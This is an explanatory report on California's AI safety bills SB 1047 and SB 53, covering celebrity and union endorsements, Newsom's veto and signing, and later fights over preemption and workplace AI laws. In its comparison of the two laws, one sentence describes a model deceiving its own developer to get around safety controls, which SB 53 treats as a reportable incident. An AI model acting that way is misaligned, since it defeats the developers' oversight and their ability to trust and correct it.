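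Later on Tuesday, Newsom spoke in San Francisco at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him. On stage, Newsom signed three bills against election deepfakes, which he admitted was a bit of a "stunt". He called the bills he had signed "surgical", according to a San Francisco Chronicle story in Government Technology, *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*.

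Newsom talked about SB 1047 very differently. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wasn't sure how many of the people with feelings about it had read it. He worried about its "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, and about California's lead in AI, telling Benioff, "I want to maintain our dominance." He also said he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI, but added, "I can't solve for everything."

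Just before the interview, Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that he had not made up his mind. Backstage, he had watched two AI experts argue about whether he should sign the bill. He said the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. If he meant that seriously, supporters still had a chance, and the bill's sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to his office in September. But a week before the artists published their letter, both The Verge and the Chronicle thought he was leaning toward a veto.

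### What each side could offer him

People in Hollywood had helped Newsom before. In 2021 he survived a recall election, a vote on whether to remove him from office. Mark Hamill, Alyssa Milano, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams, who all signed the artists' letter, were among his prominent supporters in that campaign, according to The Verge, and Mark Ruffalo had supported him too. Abrams then gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside Newsom, and he had inducted Ava DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame.

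Technology executives had given more to fight the recall. More than half a dozen gave over $100,000 each, the Los Angeles Times reported, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor. Conway gave $200,000, about six times Abrams's donation, and helped organise the industry against the recall, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. California limits donations to a candidate's own campaign but not to a campaign against a recall, which explains some of the gap. Conway was also one of the leading opponents of SB 1047.

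Opponents of the bill also paid lobbyists. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though that covered dozens of other policies too. Garrison Lovely and a co-author wrote in *Lies and deception* that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

Unions are an important source of support for any California Democrat, but they did not push hard for SB 1047. It was not among the Labor Federation's priority bills. The same weekend he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a truck bill that was a priority for both the Federation and the Teamsters. If he was willing to disappoint them over that bill, a few union endorsements were unlikely to stop him from vetoing SB 1047.

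Newsom's political future probably made the technology donors matter more. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Senator Wiener, told Politico that upsetting them was "a scary thing" for a politician who might run for president. Hollywood has wealthy Democratic donors too, so a veto also carried some risk. But the artists stood to lose nothing personally if he vetoed the bill. Investors thought the bill threatened their companies, so they were more likely to remember his decision when he next asked for money.

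*California governor sides with Silicon Valley over Hollywood* (Miller, 2024) makes the contest sound more even than it was by describing the veto as a choice between the state's two famous industries. Most AI companies opposed the bill, while the film studios and the other Hollywood unions did not get involved.

### Democrats against the bill

Several senior Democrats also opposed the bill, so Newsom could veto it without appearing to side only with business. Eight of California's Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him on 15 August asking him to veto it. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed it too. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

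Pelosi was close to Newsom and may have had a second motive for intervening. Wiener wanted her seat in Congress, which her daughter was also expected to seek. Politico reported in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener.

### The reasons in the veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied the same strict standards whether a company used a large model for a basic function or in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

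Newsom accepted the supporters' most basic claim. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Wiener pointed out in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Alexander doubted that the exclusion of small models was anyone's real reason for opposing the bill, since its critics had demanded protection for small developers.

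Newsom's point about size is a reasonable argument for a second law on smaller models, but a weak argument against regulating large ones. His point about use is better for many kinds of AI harm, such as a biased hiring tool, where the danger depends on how a company uses the model, but it works less well for the harms in SB 1047. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon won't follow rules about high-risk uses, as Alexander noted, so the developer may be the only party a law can usefully reach.

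Newsom's language was close to that of the House Democrats, whose letter Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes at length:

| Subject | House Democrats, 15 August | Newsom, September |
|---|---|---|
| State of knowledge | Methods for managing AI risks are "still in their infancy" | AI is "a technology still in its infancy" |
| Kinds of risk | "Hypothetical existential risks" against "demonstrable AI risks" | "What are demonstrable risks in AI and what are the hypothetical risks?" |
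| Economy | "Unnecessary risks for California's economy" | California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies |

The arguments Newsom shared with the artists' letter were common in 2024, so he may not have taken them from it. The closest match in his message is his line about not waiting for a catastrophe, which resembles Ruffalo's warning against "waiting for harm to be done". But Newsom introduced that line with "I agree with the author", meaning Wiener, and his message did not mention performers or unions.

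### Did Newsom "play" the artists?

Five days before the veto, The Verge cited an unnamed source who said some artists felt Newsom had "played them" and used the replica laws as "intentional misdirection". They were right to expect a veto, but misdirection seems unlikely because Newsom criticized SB 1047 in front of reporters on the same day he announced the replica laws. He could have accepted the union's thanks and said nothing about SB 1047 until the deadline. Instead, he gave supporters warning that they might lose, a week before the artists published their letter.

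There is better evidence for a milder version of the complaint, that the replica laws made the veto less politically damaging for Newsom. Afterwards, his spokesperson Bob Salladay answered critics by pointing to the AI bills the governor had signed, including those that gave performers more control over their likenesses. The press release issued on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), also listed both replica laws. Newsom clearly found the laws useful as a defence, but that doesn't show he signed them for that reason.

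Newsom also had an ordinary reason to sign both bills, since SAG-AFTRA wanted them. However, he signed AB 1836 over the objections of the film studios' trade association, as Inquirer's *Gov. Newsom signs bills to protect Hollywood actors from AI* (2024) noted.

Newsom's record also points to a simpler explanation than a trick, which is that he often vetoed union bills, whether or not he had just done the union a favor. In 2023 he vetoed an earlier version of the truck bill, safety protections for domestic workers, and longer notice of layoffs. Politico's *What Bills Newsom Signed and Vetoed* looked at 13 of his vetoes of labor bills and found that he cited cost, his usual reason, in only two. In 2024 he vetoed the new truck bill and AB 3061, which required companies that run driverless vehicles to report more accidents, according to Organized Labor's *What Gives, Gavin?*. But he also signed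 a ban on compulsory anti-union meetings at work.

Vetoes were common. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom rejected about 18% of the nearly 1,000 bills legislators passed in the last days of the 2024 session. SB 1047 was one of those late bills and had far more powerful opponents than most.

Newsom also saw both the truck bills and SB 1047 as a threat to an industry he wanted California to lead. Technology companies didn't always get their way, though. In the same month, he signed a law against "addictive" social media feeds for children over the objections of trade groups that represent Meta and Google.

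### How supporters and opponents reacted

Pelosi praised Newsom less than an hour after the veto. The investor Marc Andreessen thanked him for choosing economic growth over "doomerism", and CalChamber (2024) said it was grateful. Lofgren also commended him and repeated her view that Congress should deal with the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

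SAG-AFTRA did not criticize Newsom in its published remarks. Its spokesperson said the union would keep working toward a safer and more ethical AI world. The union still needed him, since he had more than two years left in office and it wanted more bills passed. In October 2025 it publicly thanked him for signing SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, TheWrap reported. Sean Astin, who had written his own letter to Newsom in favor of SB 1047, was by then the union's president and one of the two leaders who signed the statement.

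The other unions that backed SB 1047 do not appear to have said anything about its defeat.

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt were much angrier in their essay for TIME. "Follow the money," they wrote, and compared Newsom's talk of innovation to the arguments chemical companies used to protect PFAS, the pollutants known as "forever chemicals". They accused him of "doublespeak" for saying he would not wait for a catastrophe while vetoing a bill meant to prevent one. They promised to "fight in greater numbers" next time. They did not accuse him of using the replica laws to mislead artists.

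They were unfair to Newsom on one point, writing that he had claimed the harms in SB 1047 were not based in "science and fact". In his message, that phrase described the risk management work he wanted experts to do, and he said plainly that the danger was real. Their charge of doublespeak is stronger, because he agreed that California needed enforceable safety rules and then left the state without any for the largest models.

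### Is there any sign of influence?

Newsom did not publicly soften his position after the endorsements arrived, as he might have if they had influenced him. He expressed doubts about the bill at Dreamforce on 17 September and vetoed it 12 days later. SAG-AFTRA had written to him before Dreamforce, so its letter might have made him less hostile than he would otherwise have been, but there is no record of his view before the letter.

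The main accounts of Newsom's decision don't give Hollywood much of a role. Politico's article on the veto describes the roles of Conway, Pelosi and Lofgren in some detail, but has one sentence on the celebrities. Emails, call logs or the memories of Newsom's staff might show that the endorsements had more influence, but neither Politico nor the Los Angeles Times cites any that do.

SAG-AFTRA also joined late. By 9 September the bill's text was final, so the union could only ask Newsom to sign it. While the bill was still in the legislature, a union with good access to the governor's office might have helped find changes he could accept. Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to amend the text.

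If the endorsements influenced Newsom, they most plausibly affected his promise of further work. He vetoed the bill but set up an expert group and committed to working with legislators on the issue the following year, when he could have dropped the subject. Pressure from the bill's supporters probably contributed to that decision, but the artists were only some of those supporters. He had also heard from leading AI scientists, employees of AI companies and the large majorities of legislators who had voted for the bill.

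The details of the promise don't suggest that he was trying to satisfy performers or unions on catastrophic risk. In his message, he said he would work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics. He named three academics and policy experts to help lead the effort, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called it "ironic" to give the job to people who had been so outspoken against the bill.

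Newsom's administration announced in its veto-day press release that it would bring "labor stakeholders" together with private companies to discuss the use of AI at work. This may have been a gesture to unions after a weekend of vetoes, but SB 1047 had nothing to do with AI in ordinary workplaces.

Newsom had also committed to some work on catastrophic risk before the endorsements. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which required the state's emergency office to study how AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that might cause mass casualties. That work had begun under an executive order he issued in September 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and while SAG-AFTRA's members were still on strike against the studios.

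## Did the same supporters back SB 53?

Three of the five labor organizations that backed SB 1047 also supported SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, and this time all three were on the legislature's official lists. SAG-AFTRA was not on those lists, and no letter or statement from the union about the bill seems to be public. No one appears to have organised a second artists' letter.

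### From the working group to a new bill

The experts Newsom turned to after the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published on 17 June 2025, they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", without endorsing any bill. Companies would disclose how they test their largest models, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. As a warning, they cited the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

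The report also helped Senator Scott Wiener answer one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it was not based on enough evidence. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, quotes a passage in which Newsom's own experts wrote that the evidence of AI helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown even since their March draft.

Wiener's SB 53 had already passed the Senate 37–0 in May, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. On 9 July he announced amendments based on the working group's advice. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed the amendments. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly independent audits from 2030, according to its staff's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

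The audit provisions stayed in the bill for less than two months. Legislators removed them and several other provisions on 5 September to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 on 12 September. The Senate agreed the next day by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), close to its 30–9 vote for SB 1047.

### What the law kept and dropped

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
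|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
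| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
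| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses and how it protects its models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The state does not set standards for these practices, but a company must follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

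Under SB 53, a company that promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test. If it runs the test, finds a serious danger, discloses the result and releases the model anyway, it may have complied, unless its own framework ruled out the release. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if it left an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

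SB 53's reporting rule is also weaker than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights, but under SB 53 the theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident before anyone is hurt, when a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

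The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The 11 September staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), described the final penalties as "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

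Like SB 1047, SB 53 did nothing about digital replicas, copyright or job losses. It also offered less protection against disasters than the earlier bill, because it relied on the public and the state to notice when a company's plans were inadequate.

### Three seats for labor

SB 53 gave unions a firmer role in planning CalCompute. SB 1047 did not specify how many of the planning consortium's 14 members should come from labor organizations. SB 53 reserves three seats for "impacted workforce labor organizations" and lets the Speaker of the Assembly fill them, according to the bill text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. Academic institutions and technology experts get four seats each, and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups share three.

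The consortium is supposed to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on how to build, pay for and run the cluster. The report must also cover the role of the state's existing public workforce, as it would have under SB 1047. That requirement should interest SEIU, which represents many public employees.

The members who hold these seats have little power because they are unpaid and can only make recommendations. The consortium can't start work until the legislature funds it, and the Government Operations Agency estimated the cost at $2.5 million. As of May 2026, the legislature had provided no money, according to California Compute, an advocacy site that encourages people to apply for the seats.

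The seats are a weak explanation for union support, because SEIU and the Iron Workers had endorsed SB 1047 before it offered labor any role. The seats could have mattered more to the Labor Federation, which first appeared on the legislature's lists in 2025, but no document connects them to its appearance there.

### Supporters in 2024 and 2025

The 2025 column comes mainly from two official lists. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the names that Senate staff verified on 9 September, and the Assembly committee's list is from 11 September.

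| Group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers' district council | Registered support | Registered support and a joint letter |
| SEIU California | Registered support and brief statements at two hearings | Registered support |
| Labor Federation | Named by the sponsors on the day of the veto | Registered support and a joint letter |
| UFCW | Named by the sponsors on the day of the veto | Not on either list |
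| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom and a public campaign | Not on either list |
| National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) | Letter to Newsom | Not on either list |
| Film, television and music figures | Letter from more than 125 people | "Celebrities", according to a sponsor's affiliate |
| National Organization for Women and Fund Her | Letters to Newsom | Not on either list |
| ParentsTogether Action | Letter to Newsom | Registered support and a letter to Newsom |
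| Encode and Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Sponsors |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not on either list |
| Secure AI Project | None known | Sponsor |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Endorsement |

Some people stayed involved even when their organisations did not. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024, signed a letter supporting SB 53 on behalf of Encode. Evelina Ayrapetyan, who had written to Newsom jointly with the head of NAVA, signed the same letter for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, but NAVA did not sign it.

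### Earlier and more formal support from unions

The legislature's lists had shown at most two labor bodies backing SB 1047 at a time. In 2025 they showed three, including the Federation.

On 7 August, the Federation and the Iron Workers also signed a joint letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Encode AI (2025) published. Ivan Fernandez signed for the Federation and Keith Dunn for the Iron Workers, but SEIU did not sign. Most of the other 32 signatories came from AI safety groups, technology companies and other advocacy organisations.

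In the letter, they argued that the benefits of "avoiding catastrophic harm" greatly outweighed the cost of the bill. They listed AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI as the risks the bill addressed. They did not mention jobs or the labor seats on the CalCompute consortium.

This is the closest thing on record to an explanation from either labor body, since neither had given a reason for supporting SB 1047. It is weak evidence of what their leaders thought, because people often sign coalition letters they didn't help write. But it does show that both bodies were willing to sign an argument about catastrophe with no mention of work.

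The Federation's support for SB 53 also weakens the idea that it backed SB 1047 in 2024 out of loyalty to SAG-AFTRA. It supported SB 53 by early August 2025, with no sign that SAG-AFTRA was involved. It may still have acted out of loyalty to other allies, including the Iron Workers, which had supported both bills.

The unions may have registered support for a stronger bill than the one Newsom signed. The August letter described the version with independent audits, and Assembly staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the 5 September amendments. No union is known to have withdrawn its support.

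The lists of supporters show that labor backed SB 53 as well as SB 1047. But supporting SB 53 also required little of the unions, and one that joined the coalition only as an easy favour in 2024 could have done the same in 2025. The lists therefore don't show whether the unions were really concerned about catastrophic risk or were acting out of goodwill toward the sponsors.

### What SAG-AFTRA's absence means

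SAG-AFTRA's absence from the 2025 lists doesn't show that it opposed SB 53 or had lost interest. The union was missing from the lists for SB 1047 too, because it wrote to Newsom only after both houses had voted. The Senate list for SB 53 was verified before the final votes, so it could not have included a letter sent that late.

The lists could also omit recent endorsements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the week of the final votes and is missing from the Senate list of 9 September, but it appears on the Assembly list two days later. SAG-AFTRA is on neither list.

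A better test is whether the union wrote to Newsom between 13 September, when the bill passed, and 29 September, when he signed it. No such letter seems to have been published. The union may have written privately, but there is no sign of a public effort like the one SAG-AFTRA made in 2024.

The union was probably not hostile to SB 53, since its president by October 2025 was Sean Astin, who had campaigned for SB 1047. TheWrap reported that the union thanked Newsom that month for SB 683, which shows that it was following his decisions on AI bills closely. Its leaders probably knew about SB 53 and either supported it privately or saw no need to get involved.

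### Which celebrities?

The claim that celebrities supported SB 53 comes from *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025), a press release Economic Security Project issued the day Newsom signed the bill. The organisation, which is affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill had backing from "AI companies, researchers, celebrities, and civil society groups" but did not name any celebrities.

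While Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, Wiener's office published a collection of endorsements. It quoted eight people, none of them actors or union officials. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the head of AI at the children's media group Common Sense Media, and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who had helped create a popular video game in the 1990s.

Some celebrities may have supported SB 53 in social media posts that reporters did not cover, or the press release may have been counting people who had supported SB 1047. The sponsor, Economic Security California Action, described the new law in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) as the end of a "multi-year campaign". By that account, the artists who supported SB 1047 in 2024 helped win SB 53. The press release's claim is too vague to show that Hollywood backed SB 53.

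The sponsors did organise a public letter to Newsom, but with different allies. On 24 September 2025, exactly a year after the artists' letter, Encode and 22 other organisations asked him to sign SB 53. Most worked on child safety, youth issues or technology policy, and none was a union or an artists' group. The signatories compared AI with social media, which they said had "irreparably damaged" a generation of young people (Encode AI, 2025). They argued that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, might have come forward years earlier if a law like SB 53 had protected them.

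The 2025 letter was much gentler in tone than the artists' letter. The signatories began by pointing out that SB 53 was based on recommendations from Governor Newsom's own working group. They repeated much of the August letter to the Assembly almost word for word, including an outdated line about reporting incidents to the Attorney General. By then the bill sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services. This looks like a routine campaign letter that took less effort than the website, videos and interviews of 2024.

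Encode had reportedly recruited performers for SB 1047, so it probably still knew whom to ask. It is therefore more likely that the organisers did not try to repeat the Hollywood campaign than that dozens of actors turned them down, though no account of their planning is available.

### Why was the campaign quieter?

SB 53 was less ambitious than SB 1047, so supporters had less to gain from it. A bill that mainly makes companies publish their safety plans is also harder to promote in a thirty-second video than one that might stop them from releasing a dangerous model. But SB 53 still had opponents. According to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, Meta and OpenAI were among the largest and most vocal, and OpenAI warned Newsom that the bill would duplicate other rules. Technology companies were also putting millions of dollars into political groups that support industry-friendly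 candidates.

KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives a different impression of Meta, quoting a spokesperson who called the law "a positive step". Both accounts may be right, because Meta had little to gain from attacking a bill Newsom had already signed. Either way, artists who distrusted AI companies could still have found some to oppose.

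Anthropic's support made it harder to present SB 53 as a contest between the public and Silicon Valley, as the artists had done with SB 1047. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported, and it told legislators that the bill would make practices it already followed legally required. It also praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The endorsement gave the sponsors an advocate from inside the industry, so they had less need of famous names to attract attention.

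SAG-AFTRA sponsored a different bill, AB 412, on the use of copyrighted works to train AI, whose author presented it with union representatives in March 2025 (SAG-AFTRA). The union also campaigned for more state support for film and television jobs, and said that over 100 union and guild members would travel to Sacramento for a budget hearing and a day of lobbying (SAG-AFTRA). Officers of two other film unions, the IATSE locals for camera crews and for grips and other set workers, joined the digital rights group EFF (2025) in a letter asking Newsom to sign SB 7, a bill on AI in the workplace.

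This can explain why SAG-AFTRA did not run a campaign for SB 53, but it does not explain well why the union didn't send even a short letter. In September 2024, the union had two AI bills of its own waiting for Newsom's signature and still found time to support SB 1047.

Artists were also still interested in AI. More than 420 entertainment figures signed a 2025 letter against weakening copyright law for AI companies, over three times as many as signed the SB 1047 letter. Ava DuVernay and Mark Ruffalo signed both, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter*. The copyright letter concerned the artists' own work, which may be why it was easier to organise.

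By October 2025, Joseph Gordon-Levitt had turned to the effect of chatbots on children. He called Newsom "too scared" to sign a bill on the subject and suggested that the governor feared the technology industry's new political groups, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as ‘Too Scared’*. The article does not mention SB 53, which Newsom had just signed over the objections of some of the same companies. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt were still fighting AI companies a year after their angry essay on the SB 1047 veto, but neither is known to have campaigned for SB 53.

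The most likely reason for the quiet is that Newsom needed little persuading. This time his office had helped shape the text, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom hinted at his support while talking with Bill Clinton the week before he signed the bill, and GovTech reported that the signature came as "no surprise" to people following it. The California Democratic Party was also on the Senate's list of supporters, whereas several of the state's leading Democrats had asked for a veto of SB 1047 in 2024.

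SAG-AFTRA and the artists therefore had no likely veto to prevent, unlike in 2024. Newsom also signed the bill well before his 12 October deadline, reported in StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*. If artists had planned a letter for six days before the deadline, as in 2024, it would have come out on 6 October, a week after he signed.

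## Did the alliance hold in later fights over AI law?

The alliance mostly did not hold. In 2025 and 2026, unions, performers and AI safety groups took part in fights over federal preemption (federal law overriding state law), AI in the workplace, and new rules for AI developers. They rarely opposed each other but seldom signed the same documents.

| Document | What it supported | Unions and artists | AI safety groups |
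|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Senate leaders, May 2025 | Keeping state AI laws | SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, Actors' Equity, NAVA and others | None |
| Letter to Newsom on SB 7, October 2025 | Human review when software disciplines or fires workers | Labor Federation, SEIU California, UFCW, IATSE and others | None |
| Supporters of SB 947, June 2026 | A narrower version of SB 7 | Labor Federation and many other unions | None |
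| Supporters of AB 1405, July 2025 | A register of AI auditors | None | None |
| Supporters of SB 813, July 2026 | Standards for AI audits | None | Alliance for Secure AI, with Encode and the Secure AI Project in favor if amended |

The joint letter for SB 53 in August 2025, which both Encode and the Labor Federation signed, was an exception.

### Federal preemption

On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI. It did not distinguish between kinds of AI law, so it threatened both performers and AI safety groups. California would have struggled to enforce AB 2602 and AB 1836, its laws on digital replicas. SB 53 was still in the legislature and might have had no effect even if Newsom had signed it. The clause spared general laws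 that treated AI like any other technology, so California's older law against using a person's voice in advertising without consent would probably have survived.

The next day, 33 creative organisations wrote to Senate leaders of both parties to oppose the clause. The signatories of the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) include SAG-AFTRA, Actors' Equity, IATSE, the musicians' union, the union for opera singers and dancers, and NAVA, the voice actors' association. IATSE had stayed out of the debate over SB 1047, so in this respect the coalition of entertainment workers was broader than in 2024.

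The signatories argued that the clause would endanger state laws against deepfakes and proposals to prevent discrimination by AI. They also wanted states to be able to make AI companies disclose their training data, because artists could not otherwise prove that a company had used their work. They accepted that some subjects need one national standard. Their best argument was that Congress usually sets a minimum level of federal protection before it overrides the states, and this clause set none.

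The letter's signers wrote that the clause would undermine "public safety", but all their examples concerned deepfakes, discrimination or copyright. They did not mention frontier models or disasters. AI safety groups did not sign the letter, but this is weak evidence of a split in the alliance, because only members of the campaign signed it. Encode was fighting the clause separately.

A compromise in the Senate could easily have separated the two sides' interests. In late June, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to cut the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years and to exempt, with conditions, laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Performers might have kept their replica laws while states lost the power to regulate frontier models. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee and its music industry, soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July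 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, so performers never had to decide whether to keep fighting for laws that protected other people.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends largely on whether the government wins in court. The Justice Department announced a task force for these cases in January 2026.

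States kept passing AI laws. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* that Trump hosted AI executives at the White House at the end of September 2026 and said they had all made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. The next day, Newsom signed a group of laws on AI in the workplace. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, contrasted the White House's talk of "self-regulation" with California's new laws.

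Some AI companies now want national safety rules. In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and Newsom also called for strong federal regulation. If Congress paired such rules with preemption of state AI laws, AI safety groups might get the federal minimum they wanted while performers lost state protections and got nothing in return. Both groups have reason to oppose a ban on state laws that comes without federal safety rules, but they may disagree about a deal that combines the two.

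### Software that fires people

SB 7, a 2025 bill by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have regulated "automated decision systems", software that scores or ranks people and helps employers make decisions about them. Employers would have had to tell workers before introducing such software, have a person review decisions to discipline or fire them, and let workers see a year of their own data. In *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), Lorena Gonzalez of the Labor Federation and 36 others asked Newsom to sign the bill. They described Amazon delivery drivers who said they had lost work because of traffic jams or locked apartment buildings, and nurses whom staffing apps had dropped for missing shifts when they were ill.

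Three of the five labor organizations that backed SB 1047 signed this letter: the Labor Federation, SEIU California and the UFCW, through its Western States Council. SAG-AFTRA and the Iron Workers did not. Hollywood's crews signed through IATSE's California council and two locals. Other signatories included the digital rights group EFF, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several research institutes. None of SB 1047's three sponsors signed, not even Economic Security California Action, whose concern with corporate power was closest to labor's.

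Newsom vetoed SB 7. McNerney followed it in 2026 with SB 947, which the Labor Federation and the Teamsters sponsored. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the June version no longer required a general notice before an employer started using the software. Workers would instead receive a notice after a decision that relied mainly on it.

Under that version, a warehouse could not fire a worker solely because a program rated her too slow. If the rating was the main reason, a human reviewer would have to look for supporting evidence, such as a manager's evaluation, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer found none, or found that the rating was misleading, the employer could not use the rating against her. Each violation carried a $500 penalty, and workers could also sue for damages.

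The committee's list of supporters has 31 names, most of them unions or labor councils. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action are again missing, and so is SAG-AFTRA. SEIU California and the UFCW are missing too, although they had asked Newsom to sign the stronger SB 7. The two groups probably had not changed their minds, so a group's absence from this list is weak evidence of its position.

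The repeated absence of AI safety groups is better evidence. They had not registered support for AB 2602 in 2024, and they did not appear on the letter for SB 7 or the June list for SB 947. If unions had backed SB 1047 in exchange for help with their own bills, AI safety groups should have been among the listed supporters. They may have helped in private, or the unions may not have asked. But SB 7 and SB 947, unlike AB 2602, faced serious opposition, and another endorsement could have been useful.

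Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. He signed several other workplace AI bills the same day, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed in its announcement:

- SB 951 gives workers more information about layoffs that AI causes.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 stops employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains.
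- AB 1979 requires licensed professionals, not AI, to make clinical decisions.

Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, welcomed the new laws. She told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scored her empathy, the kind of harm labor was trying to prevent.

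Unions also put direct political pressure on Newsom over bills they prioritized. Labor leaders gave him a list of nine bills and said that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. No union is known to have made a similar threat over SB 1047. The nine included bills that SAG-AFTRA had cosponsored, so the performers' union was part of labor's larger effort despite its absence from the list for SB 947. In 2026, Hollywood and the rest of organized labor were thus more closely linked to each other than either was to AI safety groups.

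### New York's RAISE Act

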